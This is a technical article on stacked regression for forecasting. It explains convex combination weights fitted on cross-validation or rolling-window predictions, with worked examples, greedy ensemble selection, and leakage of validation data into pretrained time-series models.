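# Stacked Regression for Forecasting: Combining Models with Convex Weights Fitted on Cross-Validation Predictions

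## Why forecasts are combined and what stacking adds

Stacked regression combines the forecasts of several models into one weighted sum. Unlike other kinds of averaging, it uses weights fitted on predictions that each model made for observations outside its own training data. In most versions the weights are convex, meaning that they are all zero or more and sum to one. The models are called base forecasters, and the rule that combines their forecasts is called the stacker. Stacking is one of many combination methods, and *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces their use in retail, energy, economics and epidemiology.

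A point forecast is a single number for an unknown quantity, say 110 megawatts for tomorrow's peak electricity demand in a small city, rather than a range or a probability distribution. If demand turns out to be 104, the error (outcome minus forecast) is −6 and the squared error is 36. Squaring penalises large misses heavily and keeps the algebra simple. The goal is a forecasting rule with low risk, meaning low expected loss on future data, rather than one with low squared error on past data. If the forecast is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero, its risk under squared error is the variance of those errors.

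The past record can badly understate the risk. Wolpert, in *Stacked Generalization*, observes that anyone can reproduce a noiseless set of data perfectly with a look-up table, which is useless for any case not already in it. Real models fail less severely, but a flexible one will overfit, meaning that it fits accidents in its training data that never recur. Cross-validation is the usual check on overfitting. The analyst sets aside part of the data, fits the model on the rest, predicts the part set aside, and repeats this with other parts. Each such prediction is a held-out forecast (in machine learning, also an "out-of-fold prediction"), and the average squared error of the held-out forecasts estimates the risk. Time series need a stricter version, in which the training data always come before the data to be predicted.

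Model selection keeps the candidate model with the lowest cross-validation error and drops the others. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, objects that selection treats the chosen model as though it had generated the data and ignores any evidence in the rejected models. He allows that selection may suit someone who wants to identify the true model in a set known to contain it. A forecaster seldom has such a set, and does not need to know which model is true. The simplest alternative to selection is the equal-weight average, which gives each of the M candidate models a weight of 1/M, so there are no weights to estimate.

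Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, argued against selecting the better forecast and discarding the other, because "the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information". The discarded forecast may be based on variables that the better one left out, or it may assume a different relationship between the same variables. In the second case, they noted, a combination sometimes improves on the better forecast and sometimes does not.

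### How an average can beat its best member

Suppose one model forecasts demand of 90 megawatts, another forecasts 110, and actual demand is 104. The squared errors are 196 and 36. The equal-weight average is 100, with a squared error of 16, which is lower than either model's. One forecast was too low and the other too high, so their errors partly cancelled.

An identity known as the ambiguity decomposition describes the cancellation exactly. Write y for the outcome, fᵢ for the individual forecasts, wᵢ for any convex weights and f for the combined forecast. Then

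(y − f)² = Σ wᵢ(y − fᵢ)² − Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f)²

The first sum is the weighted average of the members' squared errors, and the second measures how far the members spread around the combined forecast. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a short proof that expands each member's error around the combined forecast. The cross term vanishes because the weighted deviations from a weighted mean sum to zero. In the example, the average squared error is 116, the spread is 100, and the difference is 16.

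The spread cannot be negative, so the squared error of a convex combination never exceeds the weighted average of its members' squared errors, though it can easily exceed that of the best member. Had demand been 112, the two forecasts would have had squared errors of 484 and 4, and their average would have had a squared error of 144. In *Forecast with Forecasts*, Kang, Cao and colleagues (2020) conclude from the identity that more diversity in a pool improves accuracy. This holds when the members' average error stays the same, but adding a forecaster whose predictions are far off raises that error as well as the spread.

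Whether a combination beats its best member over the long run depends on the variances of the errors and on how they move together. Bates and Granger worked this out for two forecasts. Let both be unbiased, with errors e₁ and e₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation ρ. Put weight w on the first forecast and 1 − w on the second. Because the weights sum to one, the error of the combination is the same mixture of the two errors, we₁ + (1 − w)e₂. Its variance is

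V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

This is a parabola in w. Setting its slope to zero gives the optimal weight on the first forecast,

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and putting w* back into V gives the smallest variance any such mixture can have,

V(w*) = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If two forecasts have uncorrelated errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the optimal weights are 0.8 on the better forecast and 0.2 on the other. The variance of the combination is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8. The better forecast alone has a variance of 1, so including a forecast with four times its error variance reduces the variance by a fifth. Equal weights give 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25, which is worse than using only the better forecast. When errors are uncorrelated, equal weights beat the better of two forecasts only if the worse one has less than three times its variance.

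Correlation changes the picture quickly. With the same two standard deviations:

| Correlation of errors | Optimal weight on the better forecast | Variance with optimal weights | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding the second forecast does not improve accuracy. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues give the general condition for two forecasts in *The forecast combination puzzle*. Both optimal weights lie strictly between zero and one only when the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 1/2 here. Above that ratio, the optimal weight on the worse forecast is negative.

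The optimal combination is always at least as accurate as either forecast, since it can give one of them all the weight. Claeskens and colleagues prove the same for any number of unbiased forecasts. But the guarantee holds only when the weights are computed from the true variances and correlations. It does not hold for weights estimated from data, which is partly why equal weights so often perform about as well in practice.

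Bates and Granger's own example shows that the gain from combining forecasts can be modest and ambiguous. They forecast an output index for the British gas, electricity and water sector with a linear trend and an exponential trend, each fitted only to earlier years. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, reports recalculated figures for 1950 to 1965. The sum of squared errors is 263.3 for the linear trend and 84.4 for the exponential trend. A combination with a weight of 0.16 on the linear trend reduces the sum to 78.8, about 7 percent below that of the better model.

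There are two reasons not to read much into that figure. The weight of 0.16 was calculated from the errors of the whole period, so nobody could have known it at the time. The forecasts were also biased, with the linear trend too low and the exponential trend too high. As the years went by, a forecaster could have corrected each forecast by the average of its own past errors. This correction reduces the exponential trend's error to 77.0, and no weighted average of the two corrected forecasts, with weights between zero and one, does better. At least some of the apparent gain from independent information therefore came from the two models' biases offsetting each other.

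### Why differing errors matter more than the number of models

It is tempting to think that a bigger pool must be a better one. Suppose M unbiased forecasters all have error variance σ² and every pair of them has correlation ρ. The equal-weight average then has error variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

As M grows, this shrinks towards zero if ρ is zero, but it never falls below ρσ² if ρ is positive. *Large Signal Libraries* (2026) restates the formula as an effective number of forecasters, M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ), which approaches 1/ρ as M grows. At a correlation of 0.5 the limit is two, so a hundred such forecasters do slightly worse than two whose errors are uncorrelated. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

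Correlations well above 0.5 do occur. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of different large language models. By the formula, three equally accurate models with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones. In epidemiology, *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that combining 28 infectious-disease models gave an improvement of 34 percent, compared with the 97 percent that independent errors would have produced. Correlated errors explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it, because most of the models were likely somewhat biased too, and averaging does not remove a shared bias.

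Hence the interest in heterogeneous base forecasters, models built on different principles. Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, combine eleven models of four kinds:

- Statistical forecasters, such as exponential smoothing, fit a few parameters to one series at a time and pick up simple patterns like trend and season.
- Tree-based forecasters treat the task as a regression and fit gradient-boosted trees, a long sequence of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones.
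- Neural forecasters fit one network with many parameters to all the series in a dataset, so that patterns common to the series can inform each forecast.
- Pretrained forecasters, such as Chronos, arrive already trained on large collections of series from many fields and forecast a new series with no further fitting.

Different kinds of models do not necessarily make different errors. If they all see only the past of the same series, they differ mainly in the form they assume, and this is the case for which Bates and Granger claimed the least benefit from combining. A pretrained model also draws on the other series in its training data. Wang and colleagues remark that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth in practice, because the models usually share information and method. To judge whether a fifth kind of model will help, a forecaster can check how its held-out errors correlate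 with those of the first four.

Even when forecasters have different information, averaging their forecasts loses some of it. Clements recounts an argument that Granger made in 1989. Suppose each of J forecasters knows one private variable, unrelated to the others, as well as some information common to all. A single model with all of this information would give each private variable its full effect, but the equal-weight average divides each of those effects by J. As J grows, the average approaches the forecast based on the common information alone. Granger's remedy was to take J times the average and subtract J − 1 times that common forecast, which is not a convex combination because the common forecast gets a negative weight. If one model can use all the data, building it may be better than averaging several partial models.

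### From combining forecasts to stacking models

Averaging judgements is much older than the formula for weighting forecasts. Wang and colleagues recount that Francis Galton found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox came very close to the truth. Clements relates that Barnard averaged two forecasts of world airline passenger miles in 1963 and got a smaller error variance than either forecast had alone. In 1969 Bates and Granger used past performance to set the weights. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits Reid with parallel work in 1968 and 1969. Newbold and Granger extended the optimal weights to more than two forecasts in 1974, and in 1984 Granger and Ramanathan showed that an ordinary regression could estimate them.

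Stacking came out of machine learning. In 1992 Wolpert proposed stacked generalization, in which a second-stage model learns to predict the correct answers from the first-stage models' held-out predictions. Breiman (1996), in *Stacked Regressions*, turned this general scheme into a specific regression method and tested it on regression trees and linear models. His method combines the models linearly, with non-negative weights fitted by least squares on cross-validation predictions.

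The weights must be fitted on held-out predictions. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (Chen, Klusowski and Tan, 2023) considers a nested sequence of least-squares models, each containing all the terms of the one before and some more. The largest model always fits the training data best, so choosing weights on that data would give it all the weight, however badly it overfits.

With two base forecasters and squared error, stacking differs little from the 1969 method. Minimising the squared error over a record of past forecasts, with weights that sum to one, gives the sample version of w*. If negative weights are also ruled out, an estimate below zero becomes zero and an estimate above one becomes one. The economists' records were usually held-out already, because a forecast made in 1949 for 1950 cannot have used the data for 1950. Wolpert's scheme let an analyst produce such a record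 for any algorithm that can be refitted, and it left the choice of second stage open. Selection is then a special case in which the second stage picks the input with the lowest error, and the equal-weight average is another in which the second stage ignores the record. Wolpert called both of these second stages "extraordinarily dumb", but the equal-weight average has since proved much harder to beat than that suggests. The theorems now cited in favour of stacking came later, from other researchers.

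## How the weights are fitted on held-out forecasts

Stacking requires fitting every base forecaster several times. The early fits produce held-out forecasts, from which the analyst works out the weights, and a last fit on all the data produces the models that make the actual forecasts. Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, set out the steps in full. Their subject was classification, but the procedure for a numerical forecast is the same. With M base forecasters and n observations, it runs as follows:

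1. Split the data into K parts of nearly equal size.
2. For each part, fit all M base forecasters on the other K − 1 parts.
3. Use those fits to forecast the part left out.
4. Collect the held-out forecasts in a matrix with one row per observation and one column per base forecaster, and set the true outcomes beside it.
5. Find the weights on the columns that bring their weighted sum closest to the outcomes.
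6. Refit every base forecaster on all n observations.
7. For a new case, multiply each refitted model's forecast by its weight and add up the results.

The models from step 2 can be discarded once the matrix is complete. Each base forecaster needs K + 1 fits, so eleven forecasters and ten parts require 121 fits. Solving for the weights usually takes far less time than fitting the forecasters.

Wolpert described the procedure as learning in two spaces. The "level 0" space contains the original data. Each point in the "level 1" space has the base models' held-out guesses as inputs and the correct answer as output, so it corresponds to one row of the matrix and its outcome. He left out one observation at a time, so K = n. His example has five observations and two models, which give five level-1 points with two inputs each. He admitted that choosing the models at either level was still a "black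 art". In *Super Learner*, van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007) kept this layout and allowed any regression method at the second stage, including least squares with positive weights that sum to one.

### Why in-sample fits give the wrong weights

With the nested least-squares models of Chen and colleagues, choosing the weights by how well the models fit their own training data would give all the weight to the largest model. That model is already the best fit among a set of functions that includes every weighted sum of the models. Choosing the weights this way would take much less computation, because each model would be fitted only once.

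The damage is easiest to see when the outcomes are pure noise. Suppose there are 40 of them, with mean zero and variance 1. One model has 2 coefficients, and the other has the same 2 plus 18 more. On average, least squares with d coefficients lowers the mean squared error on the training data to 1 − d/40 and raises it to 1 + d/40 for new outcomes at the same predictor values.

| Errors measured on | Small model | Large model | Mean product of the two errors | Best weight on the small model |
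|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fresh outcomes | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.05 | 1 |

The last column comes from Bates and Granger's formula for two forecasts. On the training data it gives (0.50 − 0.50)/(0.95 + 0.50 − 1.00), which is zero. On fresh outcomes it gives (1.50 − 1.05)/(1.05 + 1.50 − 2.10), which is one, so the in-sample weights put all the weight on the forecast that should get none.

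The same bias affects models that are not nested, but it is milder. Training error understates risk more for more flexible models, so in-sample weights favour boosted trees and neural networks whether or not they forecast well.

Chen and colleagues fit the weights on the training data instead of using cross-validation, and they penalize each model for its size. The penalty starts at 2σ²d/n, where σ² is the noise variance. In the example, this adds 0.10 to the small model's error and 1.00 to the large one's. The totals, 1.05 and 1.50, equal the errors on fresh outcomes. Chen and colleagues then add a further term because the weights also adapt to the data. The method requires a known noise variance and a count of each model's coefficients. Exponential smoothing and neural networks have no comparable counts, so held-out forecasts are the practical choice for a pool that mixes them.

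### Solving for the weights

Write eₜⱼ for the held-out error of forecaster j on observation t. As with two forecasts, the error of the combination is the weighted sum of the individual errors, so its mean squared error is

wᵀSw = Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼwₖSⱼₖ, where Sⱼₖ = (1/n) Σₜ eₜⱼeₜₖ

S is the held-out error moment matrix. Its diagonal holds each forecaster's mean squared error, and the other entries hold the average products of two forecasters' errors. It differs from a covariance matrix in that nobody subtracts the average error first, so a biased forecaster pays for its bias. The stacker solves

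minimise wᵀSw subject to wⱼ ≥ 0 for every j and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. A mean squared error cannot be negative, so the objective is convex and any local minimum is also a global one, though more than one set of weights may reach it. Once S is known, the size of the problem does not depend on the length of the record. With eleven forecasters, S has 66 distinct entries whether the record has a hundred rows or a million.

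Take three models with this moment matrix:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Model 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Selection would keep model 1, with a mean squared error of 1.0. Equal weights give a mean squared error of 0.811, the average of all nine entries. The best convex weights, about (0.63, 0, 0.37), lower it to 0.742.

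The optimality conditions explain why model 2 gets zero weight even though it is more accurate than model 3. Multiplying S by the weights gives the average product of each model's error and the combination's error. Here the values for the three models are 0.742, 0.779 and 0.742. Moving a small share ε of the total weight from the current mixture to model j changes the mean squared error by about 2ε times model j's value minus 0.742. At the optimum, this difference must be zero for every model with positive weight, since otherwise a small shift toward or away from that model would reduce the error. A model with zero weight can only gain weight, so its difference must be zero or more. Model 2's difference is 0.037, and giving it a tenth of the weight would raise the mean squared error to 0.755.

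The matrix also shows that model 2's error is model 1's error plus an extra part unrelated to it, because the average product of the two models' errors is 1.0, the same as model 1's mean squared error. The extra part has a mean square of 0.4 and is slightly positively correlated with model 3's error. Model 2 therefore adds only noise when combined with model 1. Model 3 makes larger errors, but they are only weakly related to model 1's. If negative weights were allowed, the solution would be about (0.72, −0.09, 0.37), with an error of 0.739, but this gain is too small to trust on a short record.

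Several solvers can fit the weights. Ting and Witten, like Breiman, require only that the weights be non-negative, and they use Lawson and Hanson's algorithm for non-negative least squares. Bosch and colleagues get convex weights from the softmax function, which sets each weight to exp(uⱼ)/Σₖ exp(uₖ), where the numbers u can take any value. They adjust u with a gradient method. Softmax weights are always above zero, so model 2 would get a very small weight instead of zero. But the method also works with losses other than squared error, including the quantile loss that forecasters use for probability forecasts.

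### Greedy ensemble selection

Many forecasting packages use a simpler solver. Caruana and colleagues (2004), in *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*, designed it for libraries of thousands of models. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the equal-weight average of everything picked so far, as measured on the held-out forecasts. The same model can be picked again, and its final weight is its share of the picks. The weights are therefore convex automatically. On the three-model example, the picks go as follows:

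| Pick | Model added | Weights | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.000 |
| 2 | 3 | (0.50, 0, 0.50) | 0.775 |
| 3 | 1 | (0.67, 0, 0.33) | 0.744 |
| 4 | 1 | (0.75, 0, 0.25) | 0.769 |
| 5 | 3 | (0.60, 0, 0.40) | 0.744 |
| 100 | 3 | (0.63, 0, 0.37) | 0.742 |

The error rises at the fourth pick because the algorithm must add a model at every pick, and no mixture in quarters comes as close to the optimum as two thirds and one third. With more picks, the weights can change in finer steps. After 100 picks, they agree with the quadratic program's weights to two decimal places, and the algorithm has never picked model 2.

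The source code of AutoGluon, an open-source package that builds and combines forecasting models automatically, sets the default at 100 picks and drops every model with zero weight, which saves the time of running those models later. The method needs no gradients, so it can directly optimise accuracy measures that are hard to differentiate.

Greedy selection can still overfit the held-out forecasts, especially when the library is large and the record is short. *Ensemble selection*, a guide from the University of Waikato, warns that accuracy on the validation data can keep improving while accuracy on the test data gets worse. Besides allowing repeated picks, it recommends two remedies from the original paper: starting from the few best models instead of an empty ensemble, and running the selection on several random subsets of the library and averaging the results.

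### Rolling windows for time series

Random splits suit unordered observations, but in a time series they let a model train on days both before and after the one it has to predict. Suppose a daily series has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring days that fades geometrically as the gap grows. The best linear forecast from the day before has an error variance of 0.19. Using the day after as well reduces this to about 0.10. If the real task is to forecast 14 days ahead, the error variance is about 0.95, about nine times the estimate from random splits.

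Shuffled folds leak information from the days around each held-out day. A flexible model can exploit those days, while a straight trend line hardly can, so the flexible model gets too much weight. Leaving out one observation at a time, as Wolpert did, is an extreme case of the same problem. If the leakage understated every model's risk by the same factor, the weights would not change.

Rolling-origin evaluation avoids this by training only on the past. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, describe it as widely accepted best practice. Bosch and colleagues use windows exactly as long as the forecast horizon H, placed end to end. For a series of 200 days, a horizon of 14 days and five windows, their scheme looks like this:

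| Window | Fit the base forecasters on days | Forecast days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–130 | 131–144 |
| 2 | 1–144 | 145–158 |
| 3 | 1–158 | 159–172 |
| 4 | 1–172 | 173–186 |
| 5 | 1–186 | 187–200 |

The weights are fitted on held-out forecasts for days 131 to 200, then used to combine the models' forecasts for days 201 to 214. Ordinary cross-validation would have given held-out forecasts for all 200 days, but here the first 130 have none because a model needs earlier data to learn from. Each held-out window is as long as the final forecast horizon, which makes the held-out forecasts as hard as the real one. Fitting the weights on one-day-ahead forecasts would favour models that predict the next day well but may predict the second week poorly.

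An analyst who wants more rows can move the starting point forward by one day at a time instead of fourteen. The windows then overlap, so the extra rows add much less information than the same number of independent rows would. In a random walk, a 14-day-ahead error is the sum of 14 daily shocks. Two such errors from consecutive starting days share 13 shocks, which gives them a correlation of 13/14, or 0.93. Placing the windows end to end removes the overlap between windows but not the dependence within them, since a shock on the first day also affects the errors on the following thirteen. The 70 rows contain only five 14-day stretches with no shocks in common. This kind of dependence makes the weights noisier than they would be with the same number of independent rows, but does not push them in any particular direction. A standard error that treats the rows as independent will therefore be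 too small.

Bosch and colleagues extend the scheme to combine several stackers. They fit 14 stackers on the first four windows and use each to forecast the fifth. They then weight the stackers by greedy selection, based on their results on the fifth window, and refit all 14 on all five windows. The weights on the stackers, like those within each stacker, are fitted only on forecasts of data that the models being combined had not used.

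### Sharing weights across series and horizons

A retailer may need forecasts for hundreds of products, each covering many days. The weights can be the same for all of them or can vary by series, by step of the horizon, or by quantile if the forecast is a distribution. Varying the weights is reasonable because a model's accuracy relative to the others may depend on the horizon and the product. For example, exponential smoothing may be the most accurate model for tomorrow but inaccurate for the week after next, and a model that forecasts milk sales well may not work for umbrellas.

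The number of weights grows very quickly, however. With 11 models, 100 series and a 14-day horizon:

| Weights vary by | Number of weights | Held-out outcomes behind each set of 11 (five windows) |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 11 | 7,000 |
| Model and step | 154 | 500 |
| Model and series | 1,100 | 70 |
| Model, series and step | 15,400 | 5 |

In the last row, eleven weights are fitted to five outcomes. Many different weightings can fit five outcomes almost equally well, so noise determines which one is chosen. Bosch and colleagues tried 18 linear stackers that shared weights to different degrees. For point forecasts, the most restricted stacker, which used one convex weight per model for a whole dataset, had the best average rank. For quantile forecasts, the best stacker let the weights vary by quantile but not by series or step.

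*Hierarchical stacking* lets weights vary between groups but ties them together with a Bayesian prior, because fitting each group separately generally gives a larger variance and overfits. The less data a group has, the more the prior pulls its weights toward those of the other groups. The method combines probability distributions, but the same trade-off applies to point forecasts.

Sharing weights across series also requires putting their errors on a common scale. If one product sells 10,000 units a day and another sells 10, the first will dominate S and the weights will suit only that product. Bosch and colleagues divide each series' errors by its average absolute change from one season to the next, for example from one Monday to the following Monday. They choose the point-forecast weights that minimize the resulting mean absolute scaled error.

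### Smaller training sets and short records

The weights reflect how well the models from step 2 perform, but they are applied to the models from step 6, which are trained on more data. More data helps some models more than others. As a rough guide, estimating d coefficients from n observations adds σ²d/n to a linear model's risk. With σ² = 1, going from 100 observations to 200 reduces this added risk from 0.20 to 0.10 for a model with 20 coefficients, but only from 0.02 to 0.01 for a model with two. The weight learned with 100 observations will therefore be too small for the larger model.

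Using more folds narrows the gap, since each fit uses 90 percent of the data with ten folds and half with two. The theorem that van der Laan and colleagues prove for their method has the same limitation, because with V folds it compares the stacker with the best combination of models trained on n(1 − 1/V) observations. Rolling windows can leave a wider gap. In the scheme above, the fit for the first window omits the last 70 of the 200 days.

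Bosch and colleagues forecast the test period with the base forecasters from the last window, without refitting them. This saves one fit in six and keeps the final models close to the ones used to fit the weights. However, the parameters are not fitted to the latest H observations, although a model that takes recent values as inputs can still use them. Refitting seems better when the series is short or has recently changed. Skipping it makes more sense when each fit takes a lot of computation and H is a small part of the history.

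A short validation record is harder to fix, because each extra window requires another fit of every base forecaster and reaches further into the past. Bosch and colleagues varied the number of windows from one to five. Nonlinear stackers gained the most from additional windows, as expected, since they have more to estimate. Selection did best with only one window, which they take as a sign that older data are less informative about the test period. In classification, where time order played no part, Ting and Witten found that stacking improved significantly on selection in the four largest of their ten datasets, which they attribute to more accurate cross-validation estimates. In forecasting, a longer record brings that benefit only while the models' relative performance stays reasonably stable.

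### Pretrained forecasters and the held-out period

Holding out a validation window works only if the analyst controls what the models are trained on. If a pretrained forecaster's training data included that window, its forecasts for the window are not held out, however the analyst later splits the data.

Such overlap is common. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained forecasters and found 401 datasets, only 6 percent of which had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. They call this overlap direct leakage, and they also describe an indirect kind, in which the training collection contains a different series that moved with the test series. A model trained on the German DAX index through the Covid crash has information about the American S&P 500 in the same weeks, even if it never trained on that index. Renaming and rescaling make the overlaps hard to find.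 One Australian electricity dataset was training data for some models and supposedly unfamiliar test data for others.

The experiments of Bosch and colleagues illustrate how this can affect stacking. Their pool includes Chronos-Bolt, a later version of the pretrained model Chronos. According to a reply in the GitHub discussion *Does the traffic involved in the pretraining for the chronos-bolt version?*, it was trained on the same real datasets as the original. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) lists many of those datasets, and at least seven of them are also among the fifty that Bosch and colleagues used, including hourly taxi trips, daily wind-farm output and hourly electricity demand. *Chronos* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, reports that its developers kept back only the last H observations of each series that they used for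 both training and testing. The five validation windows lie in the earlier observations, which could be used for training. The whole test window was kept back only where Bosch and colleagues forecast no further ahead than the developers of Chronos did.

Leakage confined to the validation windows makes the combination less accurate without inflating its measured accuracy. Suppose model 3 in the worked example is pretrained, and leakage makes its validation errors 30 percent smaller than its errors on new data. Its weight rises from 0.37 to 0.60, and the combination has a mean squared error of 0.84 on new data, worse than equal weights. If leakage shrinks the errors by only 10 percent, the weight rises to 0.44 and the mean squared error is 0.75, barely above the optimum.

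*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) measures how much Chronos benefits on daily rainfall from having trained on the same records. The study compared 299 stretches of 576 days from American rain gauges, checked day by day to be in the released training files, with 300 stretches from neighbouring gauges in the same years that were not in the training collection. Four sizes of Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges from the training files. So did five versions of other pretrained models whose published training lists include neither group, which suggests that those gauges are harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues put an upper limit of about 5 to 6 percent on any advantage from having trained on a gauge's own record. The percentage is for cross-entropy, a loss for probability forecasts,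 so it does not convert directly into the squared errors of the example.

A second experiment helps explain the small effect. Yang and colleagues planted copies of rainfall records in a training set and continued training six models on it. Depending on the model, an exact copy had to appear 8 to 80 times before it gave a detectable advantage, and for one model, Moirai, even 320 times was not enough. They estimate that Chronos's original training included each day of a gauge's record only about once in unmixed form. TimesFM, a pretrained model from another family, also gained from near-copies and from blends with other series, so indirect leakage is a more serious concern for that model.

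This is good evidence that leakage did little for Chronos on rainfall, but the finding may not apply to other models or kinds of data. Rain is noisy and hard to memorise. The study could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5 percent or more, and the tighter limit depends on the observed difference having been in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which Moirai lost accuracy on most of the affected datasets after researchers retrained it without the benchmark's training data.

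Validation windows are safest when they were recorded after the pretrained model's release. Yang and colleagues could not use recent data for their comparison, because rainfall after the release was easier to forecast for reasons unrelated to training. That matters less for fitting weights, since all the base forecasters predict the same windows. But a recently released model leaves very few such windows. An analyst can also fit the weights twice, once on windows from before the release and once on windows from after it. A much lower weight for the pretrained model on the later windows would be consistent with leakage, though with so few windows it could also be chance.

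## Why the weights are kept non-negative and made to sum to one

Convex weights are non-negative and sum to one. Non-negativity limits how far noise in a short record can push the weights. Summing to one keeps the combined forecast at the right level, provided the base forecasts are at the right level. An analyst can impose either constraint alone, and Breiman imposed only non-negativity.

Chen and colleagues recount how Breiman came to require non-negative weights. Unconstrained weights often overfitted, even when fitted on cross-validation predictions. The base forecasts were highly correlated because they all predicted the same outcome, so he first tried a ridge constraint, which fixes the sum of the squared weights. He then settled on non-negative weights because they seemed to perform best. He left out the sum-to-one constraint because it seemed to make little difference, and his fitted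 weights summed to about one anyway. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lists him among the users of that constraint.

When outcomes lie far from zero, we would expect least squares to give weights that sum to about one even without the constraint. If demand and every base forecast are around 100 megawatts, weights that sum to 0.9 give forecasts around 90, and the resulting errors push the fitted sum back toward one. The data determine the sum of the weights much more precisely than how it is divided among the models.

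Breiman explained his results by saying that such weights make the combination "interpolating", meaning that it always lies between the lowest and highest base forecasts. This requires both constraints to hold at least approximately. For example, non-negative weights that sum to 1.05 could turn forecasts of 100 and 110 into 115.5. An interpolating combination can still be inaccurate, but its error never exceeds that of the worst base forecast for the same day.

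### Near-identical forecasts and unstable weights

Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.05. The formula of Bates and Granger gives very different weights for slightly different correlations:

| Correlation of errors | Optimal weight on the better forecast | Optimal weight on the worse forecast | Variance of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
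| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.98 | 1.65 | −0.65 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 2.68 | −1.68 | 0.93 |

The better forecast alone has a variance of 1, so even the extreme weights in the last row reduce the variance by only 7 percent. A short record is not enough to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.95 from one of 0.98. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, show that the optimal weight is discontinuous where the two variances are equal and the correlation is one. Near that point, a tiny change in the variances or the correlation can turn a large positive weight into a large negative one. Clemen and Winkler (1986) warned that the sample covariance matrix is unstable without a large data set, particularly at the high correlations common among economic forecasts.

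Regression has the same problem, known there as collinearity. If an analyst regresses T outcomes on two forecasts, the variance of the first estimated weight is

var(ŵ₁) = (1/T) × 1/(1 − r²) × var(e)/var(f₁)

where r is the correlation between the forecasts themselves and e is the error of the combination. Take 50 outcomes, forecasts with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, a combined error of 5 megawatts and r = 0.99. Each weight then has a standard error of 0.50. The two estimates have a correlation of −0.99, so when one is too high the other is too low by nearly the same amount, and their sum has a standard error of only 0.07. If the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5, about one sample in three will give one of the forecasts a negative weight.

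When the two forecasts are close together, it hardly matters how the weight is divided between them, even if the weights are unstable. In this example, estimating the split raises the squared error by only about 2 percent. Unstable weights can become harmful when the forecasts move apart. Weights of 3 and −2 turn forecasts of 100 and 101 into 98, which may be harmless. If a heatwave later changes one model's forecast but not the other's, the same weights turn 100 and 110 into 80. Convex weights would keep the combination between 100 and 110.

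The other danger is having too many weights. Radchenko and colleagues tested this on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected forecasts of inflation, economic growth and unemployment from about 100 forecasters every quarter since 1999. They kept those who had responded in at least 24 quarters and tested the combinations on 16 quarters from 2014 onwards. When the weights only had to sum to one, the estimated weights for two-year growth forecasts ranged from −30 to 25. The table gives mean squared errors relative to the equal-weight average, so a value below 1 means the fitted weights did better.

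| Target and horizon | Sum to one only | Sum to one, no weight below −0.5 | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 1 year | 8.96 | 2.01 | 0.87 |
| Inflation, 2 years | 3.81 | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| Growth, 1 year | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Growth, 2 years | 5.34 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Unemployment, 1 year | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Unemployment, 2 years | 4.63 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Requiring non-negative weights changed the method from losing to equal weights in five of the six cases to beating them in all six. The first column probably overstates the harm that allowing negative weights usually does, because many forecasters skipped quarters and each covariance was computed only from the quarters that both forecasters in a pair had in common. Sixteen quarters of one-year and two-year forecasts also provide few independent tests.

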